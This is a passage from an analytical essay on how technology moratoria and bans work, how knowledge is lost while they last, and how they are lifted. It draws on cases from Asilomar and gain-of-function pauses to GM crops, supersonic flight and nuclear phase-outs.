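Opponents have stopped even small solar geoengineering experiments. Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 to test their equipment without releasing any particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people of the region, objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. That spring, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California,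 as a first step towards brightening clouds. The city ordered them to stop. Its consultants then found no measurable health risk, but the city council voted against letting the work resume.

Legislators have since turned some of this opposition into law. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law allows up to five years in prison. Many supporters of these bills believed a conspiracy theory that aircraft were already spraying the population with chemicals. The theory spread from state to state much as Hanson would predict, although the people spreading it were not part of the world's elite.

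The Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, after Make Sunsets, a small American company, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without permission. But work continued elsewhere. Make Sunsets carried on in Nevada. In 2025, a British government research agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. The same year, Stardust, a company founded by former Israeli government scientists, raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. It says it will deploy them only at the request of governments.

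Neither account fully explains what has happened with geoengineering. Activists and officials in several countries blocked research for similar reasons, but private funders and one national government kept the field going. As warming gets worse, governments will have more to gain from defecting, and fear of blame may not hold them back for long.

### Breaking a ban in secret

If governments obey a ban mainly because they fear blame, they have much less reason to obey it when they can break it in secret. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but soon after signing it, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work was done inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus.

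The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

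Rivalry with the United States helped start the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Some Soviet officials assumed that the United States was also cheating on the ban, though it had given up its biological weapons. Rivalry also helped Soviet biology recover from an earlier restraint. From 1948 until the mid-1960s, the state had suppressed modern genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories, and Soviet biologists had fallen far behind. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership to fund molecular biology by stressing its military uses. Cardwell's law had held within the Soviet Union until competition with another country ended the stagnation, but it did so by encouraging dangerous work on weapons.

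The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme, even after it publicly accused the Soviet Union in the early 1980s of breaking the ban. Going by the first table, it should have restarted. But the Americans already had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in biological ones, so they lost little by keeping to the ban even if the Soviets did not.

Breaking a ban in secret does little to prevent stagnation, however. A state can hide a weapon until it needs it, but it can't secretly sell a medicine, run an airline or supply cheap electricity. Secret laboratories could preserve knowledge of a banned civilian technology, perhaps for decades, and make it easier to revive. But the public would get very little of the benefit until some government was willing to break the ban openly.

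## What is lost while a technology is held back

If everyone obeys a ban on a technology, people stop practising it, and some of what the experts knew is lost when they retire. Secret laboratories could preserve the technology, mainly because people there would keep practising it. The companies and customers who would have asked for the ban to end may disappear too. Both losses grow with time, so a long restraint could be harder to reverse than a short one, even if its rules never change.

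### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and stored, while tacit knowledge has not been written down and perhaps cannot be, according to the definitions quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*. A bread recipe is explicit knowledge, but the feel for when the dough is ready is tacit, and bakers mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it.

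The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 study, now a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that nuclear weapons might be uninvented, contrary to the common view. They reasoned that if bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, and nobody designs or builds a bomb for about two generations, that knowledge might vanish. The drawings and reports would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it rather than copy it.

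Nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories described in interviews how people design weapons, without discussing classified matters or how any particular weapon works. Designers said that even their best computer programs left out important physics, and they thought a prediction was pretty good if the explosion came within 25 percent of it. They relied on experience to know which results to trust. A newcomer took about five years to become useful, and by one estimate the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to write all this knowledge down in a classified textbook and found it impossible.

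The history of the first bombs also supports the argument. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, who had to work out problems such as how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles. Soviet and British scientists later tried to reproduce an American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that these scientists had reinvented more than they had copied.

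According to the interviews, some senior staff left the American laboratories during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. A test after the moratorium revealed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. Three years without testing had made them overconfident, though they still knew how to build a bomb.

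MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to exaggerate the loss. Unlike the first builders, later ones would know that a bomb was possible. They could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry or from work with conventional explosives. And a crude bomb might need much less skill than the sophisticated weapons that governments have wanted.

The designers also had a professional interest in stressing experience and testing, because governments were then moving towards a test ban. Tacit knowledge fades during a halt only if nobody pays to maintain it. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 but still maintains its arsenal, and a magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes how staff work to preserve old knowledge and teach it to newcomers.

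Some supporters of disarmament want the tacit knowledge behind nuclear weapons to fade. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that states can make disarmament harder to reverse by letting this knowledge erode and dismantling the institutions and supply networks behind the weapons. The same process would make it harder to reverse a mistaken ban on a useful technology.

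### Fogbank

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, decided to resume making Fogbank, a secret material. It needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government had stopped making the material around 1990 because it had no further use for it, but the effect on skills was much the same as a ban would have had.

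GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the US nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, a warhead material, in the 1980s. Almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. Officials recognised the risk but dropped the idea of an easier substitute because they had made Fogbank before and were confident they could do it again. The new plant started about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches.

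The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays a Los Alamos journal's account of how staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from old records. Their product was purer than the original, but the warheads needed one of the old impurities, so engineers had to change the process to put it back. The records evidently did not show that the impurity mattered.

The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to fixing Fogbank production, $23 million to work on a substitute, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay. The total was less than 3 percent of the roughly $3 billion officials expected the whole refurbishment to cost.

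The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank but admitted that losing experienced staff had made the work harder (*NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, republished by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009). The Center thought that bad planning had done at least as much damage as the lack of a trained workforce. GAO's findings support this view. The NNSA had used its pilot plant less than planned, and the manager of the warhead programme had no authority over construction of the new plant.

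Fogbank shows that a gap of about ten years can make a restart slow and expensive, even for a rich government that still employs weapons scientists. But the agency recovered the process. Progress in computer modeling had also made a substitute more credible by 2007, so the lost knowledge mattered less.

### When nobody is left to ask

A working industry has owners, employees and customers who will complain about a bad rule. After a long ban, there may be nobody whose job depends on ending it. The owners of Germany's closed reactors, for instance, are not asking to reopen them.

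Suppose a campaign against a ban would cost $20 million and raise the chance of repeal by five percentage points. If repeal would bring the industry $1 billion in profits, the campaign is worth $50 million to the industry. An established company that expected half the profits would gain $25 million from the campaign, so it would pay for the campaign itself. A new company that expected a tenth of the profits would gain only $5 million and would not. If the ban has destroyed the established company, the ban may therefore survive even though the campaign would be well worth its cost to the industry.

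The ban's supporters can also lose interest, as people forget the original harm and campaign groups take up other causes. Whichever side stays organised therefore gains an advantage over time, though possibly neither will stay organised.

### Supersonic flight over land

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, after sonic booms from test flights had angered the public. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency objected to the booms rather than to speed itself. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited. The agency still issued special permits for tests, partly so that builders of future aircraft could show they had solved the problem.

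Few Americans with money at stake opposed the ban, because Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. The British-French Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, and nobody replaced it. With no company building supersonic aircraft, the FAA had little reason to hurry in setting noise limits for them. It proposed new takeoff and landing limits in 1990 but withdrew them in 1994, saying it needed more research.

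NASA, members of Congress and a start-up rebuilt the case for changing the rules. NASA studied how to keep sonic booms from reaching the ground, and in 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead in writing new rules. Boom Supersonic, founded in 2014, built a small test aircraft, the XB-1, which BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes as the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier. In February 2025, under a special FAA permit, the XB-1 flew faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground.

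In a technique called Mach cutoff, an aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound, so that its shock waves bend upwards before they reach the ground. They bend because sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above it. Concorde cruised at twice the speed of sound, which was far too fast for this.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days (DLA Piper, 2026). The agency missed that deadline and announced a proposal more than a year after the order (FAA, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming*, 2026). The proposal would let operators fly at supersonic speed if they showed that the boom would add no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure at the surface, compared with about 2 pounds per square foot for Concorde's boom.

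The public had until 17 August 2026 to comment on the proposal. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reported that environmental and noise groups were already preparing to object. The ban therefore still had some supporters. Congress was also considering a bill on the subject, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

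Repeal alone would not bring supersonic airliners into service, because the FAA must still set takeoff and landing noise limits for them. The president's order gives it until June 2027 to finish its noise standards. The proposal also shows how hard it is to count the benefits of a technology nobody uses. Its summary of costs and benefits quantifies only one benefit, about $2.4 million in savings on flight permits.

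### Psychedelic research

In the 1950s and early 1960s, psychiatrists tested LSD as a treatment for alcoholism, anxiety and other conditions. They published more than a thousand papers, though many of the studies lacked proper control groups. In 1970 Congress placed LSD and psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms, in Schedule I. This category is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision.

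Scientists could still apply to study Schedule I drugs, but they needed a special registration, secure storage and a legal supply. By the end of the 1970s, American research on giving psychedelics to patients had nearly stopped. The law was only one cause. The Swiss company Sandoz had stopped supplying LSD in the mid-1960s, the 1962 drug amendments required better evidence, and widespread recreational use had damaged the field's reputation.

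The condition for leaving Schedule I was also difficult to meet. A drug generally needs an accepted medical use, which usually takes large trials to establish, and companies had little reason to pay for trials of old compounds whose patents had expired.

Research resumed anyway. Rick Strassman, a psychiatrist at the University of New Mexico, spent about two years getting permission to give volunteers DMT, another psychedelic, and began in 1990. Swiss and German scientists started similar studies around the same time. In 2006 a team at Johns Hopkins University published an influential study of psilocybin in healthy volunteers, and in 2016 two American trials found that the drug eased anxiety and depression in cancer patients.

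Scientists did all this while the drugs stayed in Schedule I. LSD, psilocybin and the related drug MDMA were all still there at the start of 2026, and the FDA had approved none of them as a medicine. In 2024 it turned down MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for another trial. Psilocybin's prospects were better. In 2025 the company Compass Pathways reported that in its first large late-stage trial, a single dose had reduced severe depression modestly more than a placebo.

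Some governments allow more than the FDA does. Australia has let authorised psychiatrists prescribe psilocybin and MDMA for certain conditions since 2023. Oregon and Colorado license centres where adults can take psilocybin under supervision, although federal law still forbids it. Research has recovered much more fully than ordinary medical use.

### What the revivals drew on

Old documents helped in both cases. The FAA based its proposed limit partly on a 1980 study of Concorde's booms over New England. Psychedelic researchers had the early papers and the help of William Richards, a psychologist who had worked in one of the last American programmes in the 1970s. He helped the Johns Hopkins team prepare volunteers and guide them through their sessions. If the halt had lasted another twenty years, the team probably could not have drawn on his experience.

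Other skills survived in neighbouring fields. Air forces never stopped flying supersonic jets, and Boom's XB-1 used engines of a type designed for military aircraft, but an airliner needs different engines. Rolls-Royce ended its work with Boom in 2022, and when no other big manufacturer took its place, Boom decided to develop its own engine. The chemist David Nichols, who already had a licence to work with psychedelics, made DMT and psilocybin in a university laboratory for the American studies.

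Psychedelic research and supersonic flight both needed funders before there was a market. Small charities, founded in 1986 and 1993, kept psychedelic research going with private donations, and the US government did not fund a trial of a psychedelic as a treatment until 2021. The donors did not expect a share of any profits, so they could support work whose expected returns would deter a new company. NASA funded work on supersonic flight, as did investors prepared to take a large risk.

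Better tools helped aircraft engineers more than psychedelic researchers. Engineers could test designs on computers and build fewer wind tunnel models, and better weather data made it easier to plan Mach cutoff flights, in which the sonic boom doesn't reach the ground. Brain scanners gave psychedelic researchers new questions to study, but their basic method of giving someone a drug and watching closely had hardly changed.

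Losing plants, suppliers and skilled staff mostly delays a technology's return. People can replace them if they know the technology once worked and related industries survive. Losing every funder is more serious, though a single rich donor or interested government can reverse it. A ban that also stopped research could prevent a return altogether, because nobody could gather the evidence needed to lift the ban. The 1973 flight rule and Schedule I both allowed research, and the revivals began with it.

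These cases may make revival look easier than it is, since technologies that nobody revived are less likely to be written about. The cases also involve only technologies that people had already built or used. If a technology is banned before it has ever existed, there are no past experts to consult and no proof that the technology can work. Superintelligent AI would be in that position, but the companies that want to build it could stay in business by selling weaker systems, so a ban would probably continue to have opponents.

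## How past moratoria came to be lifted

The best-known moratorium in science lasted about seven months. By 1973 biologists had learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces. Some worried about putting the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or, if they carried genes from a tumour virus, cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments.

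The committee also described how the halt might end. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), scientists were to wait until they had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The committee called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to prepare guidelines. Everyone who stopped work therefore knew roughly when the halt would be reconsidered.

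### Biologists end their own halt

About 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in the last week of February 1975. On the final morning Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, asked for a vote on a statement that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Nearly everyone agreed. Only four or five people voted against the conference's full statement, including James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the full statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

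The scientists voting had themselves missed discoveries and fallen behind competitors because of the halt. They knew exactly which experiments they were not doing, whereas a drug regulator hardly notices a medicine that nobody invents. They also feared what outsiders might impose. On the last evening, lawyers had told them about negligence suits and regulatory agencies, and Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later that year, thought this made them more determined to agree on their own rules.

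The NIH issued full guidelines for recombinant DNA research in the summer of 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes two kinds of containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Biological containment used weakened bacteria, and at its middle level only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed higher levels of containment, and scientists could do most of the work they had put off if they built the right laboratory.

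Debate over the research intensified after the halt ended. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts that on the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. The council settled for a three-month suspension of the riskier work and later extended the suspension. It appointed a board of local residents to study the matter, and in February 1977 it followed the board's advice to let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Members of Congress proposed national laws, but none passed.

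Loosening the guidelines took longer than ending the halt. The guidelines allowed for amendments but set out no clear procedure for making them, and while Congress was considering a new regulator, officials were wary of relaxing anything. The first substantial relaxation came at the end of 1978. By then scientists had tested some of the original fears. In one set of experiments, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria inside a maximum-containment laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. Officials relaxed the guidelines much faster in the early 1980s, and the episode probably set research back by two or three years at most.

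The rules that replaced the halt are still in force after fifty years. In August 2026 the NIH (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified germs, and remove paperwork for low-risk experiments.

A small scientific community can lift an informal restraint even more quickly. For years climate scientists avoided research on cooling the planet. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the subject in a major climate journal, and Korzekwa reports that the number of papers a year rose more than twentyfold within two years. Activists and local officials continued to oppose outdoor experiments, because their opposition had never depended on the scientists' taboo.

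### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, for example by helping a virus spread between mammals. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin created forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, leading flu researchers promised to stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments could discuss them. The discussions took longer than expected, and the researchers ended their pause in January 2013.

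The US government imposed a broader pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the NIH said the pause would continue until broad deliberation produced a new government policy. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported 21 halted projects. The NIH later made exceptions for ten of them.

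Officials could meet that exit condition themselves, since they only had to write a policy, not prove the research safe, but they still took more than three years. On 19 December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing proposals, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that an expert panel would first judge the safety, benefits and ethics of any project that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. The department later approved work at the two laboratories whose flu experiments had started the dispute.

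The restraint returned on 5 May 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until a new policy was ready. By then Covid-19 had killed millions of people, and many of Trump's officials believed that the virus had come from a laboratory. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took almost fifteen months.

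The new policy, released in July 2026, turned the suspension into a prohibition. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some experiments should not take place at home or abroad "in any circumstance". In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of such work.

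Earlier frameworks covered a limited list of pathogens. The new federal policy instead applies to research based on its possible consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). It denies federal money to seven kinds of experiment, including those that help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system and those that recreate extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu.

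A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told the outlet that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Agencies had 120 days to issue detailed guidance.

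The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It covers only federally supported work, but a government working group is to consider rules or laws for privately funded research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down whole categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

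The pauses of 2014 and 2025 had almost the same exit condition, and the government met it both times. In 2017 it did so with a policy that let research resume under review, and in 2026 with one that prohibited the research. Such a condition guarantees a decision, but not a decision to lift the restraint. Presidents and their officials did all of this without Congress. If one administration can lift a restraint by publishing a document, another can easily bring it back, and a later president could drop the 2026 prohibition in the same way.

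### Modified crops in Europe and Kenya

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops in October 1998 without passing any law against them. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it from farm to shop. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's council of governments, and 26 were enough to prevent the majority required for an approval.

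The EU adopted the labelling rules in 2003, and they applied from April 2004. A month later the European Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import, which ended the moratorium. Governments were still deadlocked over the sweetcorn, but the approval procedure passed deadlocked decisions to the Commission. A deadlock could therefore end the moratorium, whereas under the whaling moratorium a deadlock keeps catch limits at zero. The Commission had similar powers throughout the moratorium but had been unwilling to use them against so many governments. The labelling rules made approval easier to defend politically.

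Trade pressure probably helped end the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported such crops, complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU resumed approvals in 2004, and fear of losing the case may have hurried the Commission. In 2006 the WTO panel ruled that the EU had delayed approvals unduly, without deciding whether the crops were safe. This ruling came too late to have ended the moratorium, though news articles sometimes credit it with doing so.

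Lifting the EU's moratorium on approvals of genetically modified crops helped importers much more than European farmers. The EU now lets in dozens of these crops, mostly as animal feed, but its farmers grow only one, an insect-resistant maize planted mainly in Spain. Since 2015, member countries have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory.

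In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the strict rules for genetically modified organisms also covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, which hardly existed when governments wrote those rules. A new EU law, whose text negotiators agreed in December 2025, exempts edited plants from most of the requirements if they could also have come from conventional breeding. Breeders had argued for years that they were losing ground to competitors in countries with lighter rules.

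Kenya banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012. Two months earlier, a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini had reported that rats fed modified maize developed tumours. Other scientists pointed out that the team had used too few animals, and that the strain often develops tumours anyway. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013, but the ban stayed for almost nine more years. The government had said the ban would last until there was enough evidence that modified food was safe, but never specified how much evidence it required.

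President William Ruto's cabinet lifted Kenya's ban on genetically modified crops in October 2022, within weeks of taking office and during the worst drought in forty years. The safety evidence had changed little in recent years, but the country urgently needed maize. Opponents went to court at once. Judges first suspended the decision and later dismissed some of the cases, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal again suspended imports and planting while it considered an appeal. An earlier cabinet had adopted the ban in a day, and the attempt to lift it has led to years of litigation.

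### When keeping a ban becomes expensive

Several countries have reversed nuclear phase-outs because of concerns about energy supply, with safety playing little part. Belgium passed a law in January 2003 that forbade new reactors and required the country's seven existing ones to close after 40 years, the last of them in 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas prices soared, the government decided to keep two reactors running until 2035. In May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions.

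The other five reactors closed between 2022 and the end of 2025, two of them after the repeal. Their owner, the French company Engie, had planned for closure and did not want to extend their lives. The repeal could not quickly restore the investment and maintenance that the law had discouraged for two decades.

Sweden reversed its nuclear phase-out in stages. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010. In 2010, ten of the twelve were still running, and parliament voted by a majority of two to let companies replace old reactors at the same sites. It removed the remaining limits on the number and location of reactors from the start of 2024. Since the 2010 vote, companies have closed four more reactors, mainly because they were losing money, and have built no new ones.

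All of Japan's reactors went offline after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and a new regulator wrote stricter standards before letting any restart. It then judged the reactors one at a time, and local governments also had a say. The first restarted in 2015, and 14 were back by the end of 2025, compared with 54 before the accident. This was a graded exit like the biologists' guidelines, but expensive upgrades, lawsuits and local opposition made it far slower.

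Pressure to secure energy doesn't always lift a moratorium. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its last plants in 1990. In 2009, a government worried about imported energy passed a law to bring reactors back. Opponents forced a referendum, held three months after Fukushima, and about 94 percent voted against the plan. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. That August, 4.3 million people voted to restart it and 1.5 million voted against, but the proposal failed because it needed yes votes from a quarter of the electorate, about 5 million people.

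Restraints may also be lifted when they no longer work but still burden the companies that must follow them. During the Cold War the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which protects messages from eavesdroppers. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes how the growth of online banking and shopping made these controls burdensome for American software companies, while determined foreign users could get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1996 a committee of the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Court cases over free speech also weakened the government's position, and within a few years it had dropped most of the controls.

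To satisfy the export rules, engineers designed standards with a deliberately weak option, and these weaknesses stayed in systems long after the rules ended. Vermeer connects the practice to flaws that researchers found as late as 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the main restraints in this group. For the European moratorium, the actual length is the time between the last approval before it and the first approval after it.

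| Restraint | Start | Announced length | Actual length | Who could lift it | What replaced it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Until scientists understood the risks better | 7 months | The scientists | Graded containment rules | Rules in force, replacement drafted |
| Bird flu transmission experiments | January 2012 | 60 days | 12 months | The scientists | Reviews by funders | US funding restricted again |
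| US gain-of-function funding | October 2014 | Until a new policy | 3 years 2 months | The federal government | Case-by-case review | Lifting reversed |
| US "dangerous" gain-of-function funding | May 2025 | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | Almost 15 months | The federal government | A prohibition on funding | Not lifted |
| EU approvals of modified crops | October 1998 | Until new labelling rules | 5 years 7 months | EU governments, or the Commission in a deadlock | Labelling, tracing and case-by-case approval | Imports common, planting rare |
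| Kenyan imports of modified food | November 2012 | Until evidence of safety | 9 years 11 months | The cabinet | Case-by-case approval | Lifting suspended by a court in 2025 |
| Belgian nuclear power | January 2003 | Permanent | 22 years | Parliament | Freedom to build and extend | Two of seven reactors running |
| Swedish nuclear power | 1980 | Permanent, with closures by 2010 | 30 years | Parliament | Replacement reactors, later no limit | Six reactors running, none new |

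Every halt with a deadline for resuming work ran past it. The flu researchers stopped for six times as long as they had promised, and the 2025 suspension lasted more than three times as long as the president's timetable implied. The recombinant DNA halt ended on schedule at a planned meeting of scientists, but they had promised only to hold the meeting, not to resume work.

### Barnett's two groups

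In 2023 Barnett sorted past moratoria into those that were quickly lifted and those that became indefinite bans. He put the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the 2014 gain-of-function pause and a partial halt to genetic screening in 2013 in the first group. The screening halt came when the US Food and Drug Administration told 23andMe to stop selling health reports based on customers' DNA. The agency allowed one of the company's tests in 2015 and ten disease-risk reports in 2017. Barnett listed the bans on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and heritable human gene editing as indefinite.

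The division of moratoria into quick and indefinite ones hasn't held up well. The American moratorium on gain-of-function research has since moved from the quick group towards the indefinite one. The nuclear test halt of 1958 collapsed before the treaty of 1963, so the treaty didn't convert a working moratorium into a ban. The European and Kenyan restraints on genetically modified crops fit neither group, since they lasted for years and then ended. Moratoria seem to vary widely in how long they last, and some may be reimposed after being lifted.

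Barnett's larger claim, that a temporary halt on a frightening technology may well be extended, is better supported. The 2025 suspension is a more direct example than the German nuclear moratorium he relied on, because officials replaced the suspension with a prohibition on the same research. But they were carrying out an order from someone who already opposed that research, so the suspension, like Germany's moratorium, didn't become permanent by accident.

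### Why famous cases mislead

Nobody has compiled a complete list of moratoria, and the existing collections were made for particular purposes. Barnett was arguing against an indefinite pause on AI. AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but approached with hesitation, and studied geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such a search can show that restraint happens but not how often, because it leaves out every tempting technology that people built without hesitation.

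Korzekwa doubts whether the builders of nuclear plants could collect the benefits, and has the same doubt about the other two cases, although society stood to gain billions or even trillions of dollars. If nobody was strongly tempted, the restraint was weaker than it looks, and its long survival is weak evidence that people would hold back from a technology that would make its owner rich.

Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog, wanted to show that restraint is more feasible than people assume, and compiled a much broader list. It includes the flying shuttle, a simple weaving device that nobody introduced until 1733 although people had been weaving for thousands of years, and French hovertrains, whose abandonment he attributes to conflicts of interest among the state's elite. Neither was a moratorium that anyone could have lifted. Brief halts leave few traces, as do the unbuilt weapons that Maas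 suspects are missing from his list. For example, history books rarely mention a laboratory that suspends an experiment for two months and then resumes it.

Vermeer says he chose his four technologies partly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance for AI. That is a sensible way to choose cases for a policy debate, but it favors well-known ones.

Long moratoria are more likely to become well known because they are in force for longer. Suppose that every year governments adopt ten moratoria that last one year and one that lasts fifty. After fifty years, about 10 short ones and 50 long ones are in force at any time. Someone looking for current examples will find that five in six are long, even though ten in eleven of those adopted are short. The choice of examples can also favor short moratoria. People who want to reassure scientists like to cite Asilomar,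 where the halt was brief and the feared disasters never came.

Leaving out restraints that are still in force makes moratoria look shorter than they are. The table's five lifted halts on research, approvals or imports have a median length of a little over three years. That comparison omits restraints such as the whaling moratorium, the ban on mining in Antarctica, European bans on human cloning and the American rule against trials of edited embryos. These four have each already lasted longer than Kenya's ban, the longest of the five, so the median of all nine is almost ten years, however long the four last. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long a new moratorium would last, because adding different cases would give a different answer.

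### What lifted restraints have in common

In most of these cases, the restraint hurt the people who could lift it. The biologists at Asilomar wanted to resume their experiments, and politicians in Belgium and Kenya faced voters who were worried about energy and food. A single body, such as a conference, a cabinet or a parliament with an ordinary majority, could usually make the decision. It could also replace the restraint with graded rules, which let officials approve the safest uses first without declaring the whole technology safe, and let opponents keep some control over the rest.

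The technology also stayed in use elsewhere. During Europe's moratorium, American farmers planted modified crops on a huge scale, and Europeans could watch for harm. Belgium's neighbor France ran dozens of reactors. Supersonic flight is a partial exception, since engineers had to revive it for civilians, though air forces had kept flying supersonic jets. A worldwide restraint would provide no such demonstration, and the people maintaining it might never see the benefits they were giving up.

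These patterns are weak evidence about causes. If each restraint either has or lacks six features, there are 64 possible combinations, and the table has only eight rows. The features also tend to occur together. A halt with a narrow scope tends to have fewer people in charge of it, a clearer replacement and a less frightening danger, so it is hard to say which of these led to it being lifted. Several of the same features were also present when the US government prohibited gain-of-function research in 2026. One administration could decide alone, a new policy was on its way and other countries were free to continue.

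How soon a moratorium is lifted may depend more on how dangerous the technology is than on how the moratorium was designed. Scientists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules after tests and experience showed that most of the experiments were harmless. If an engineered bacterium had escaped in 1976 and made people ill, the same committee, following the same procedures, would probably have tightened the rules. A moratorium on a dangerous technology ought to last longer, so a long one isn't necessarily a failure.

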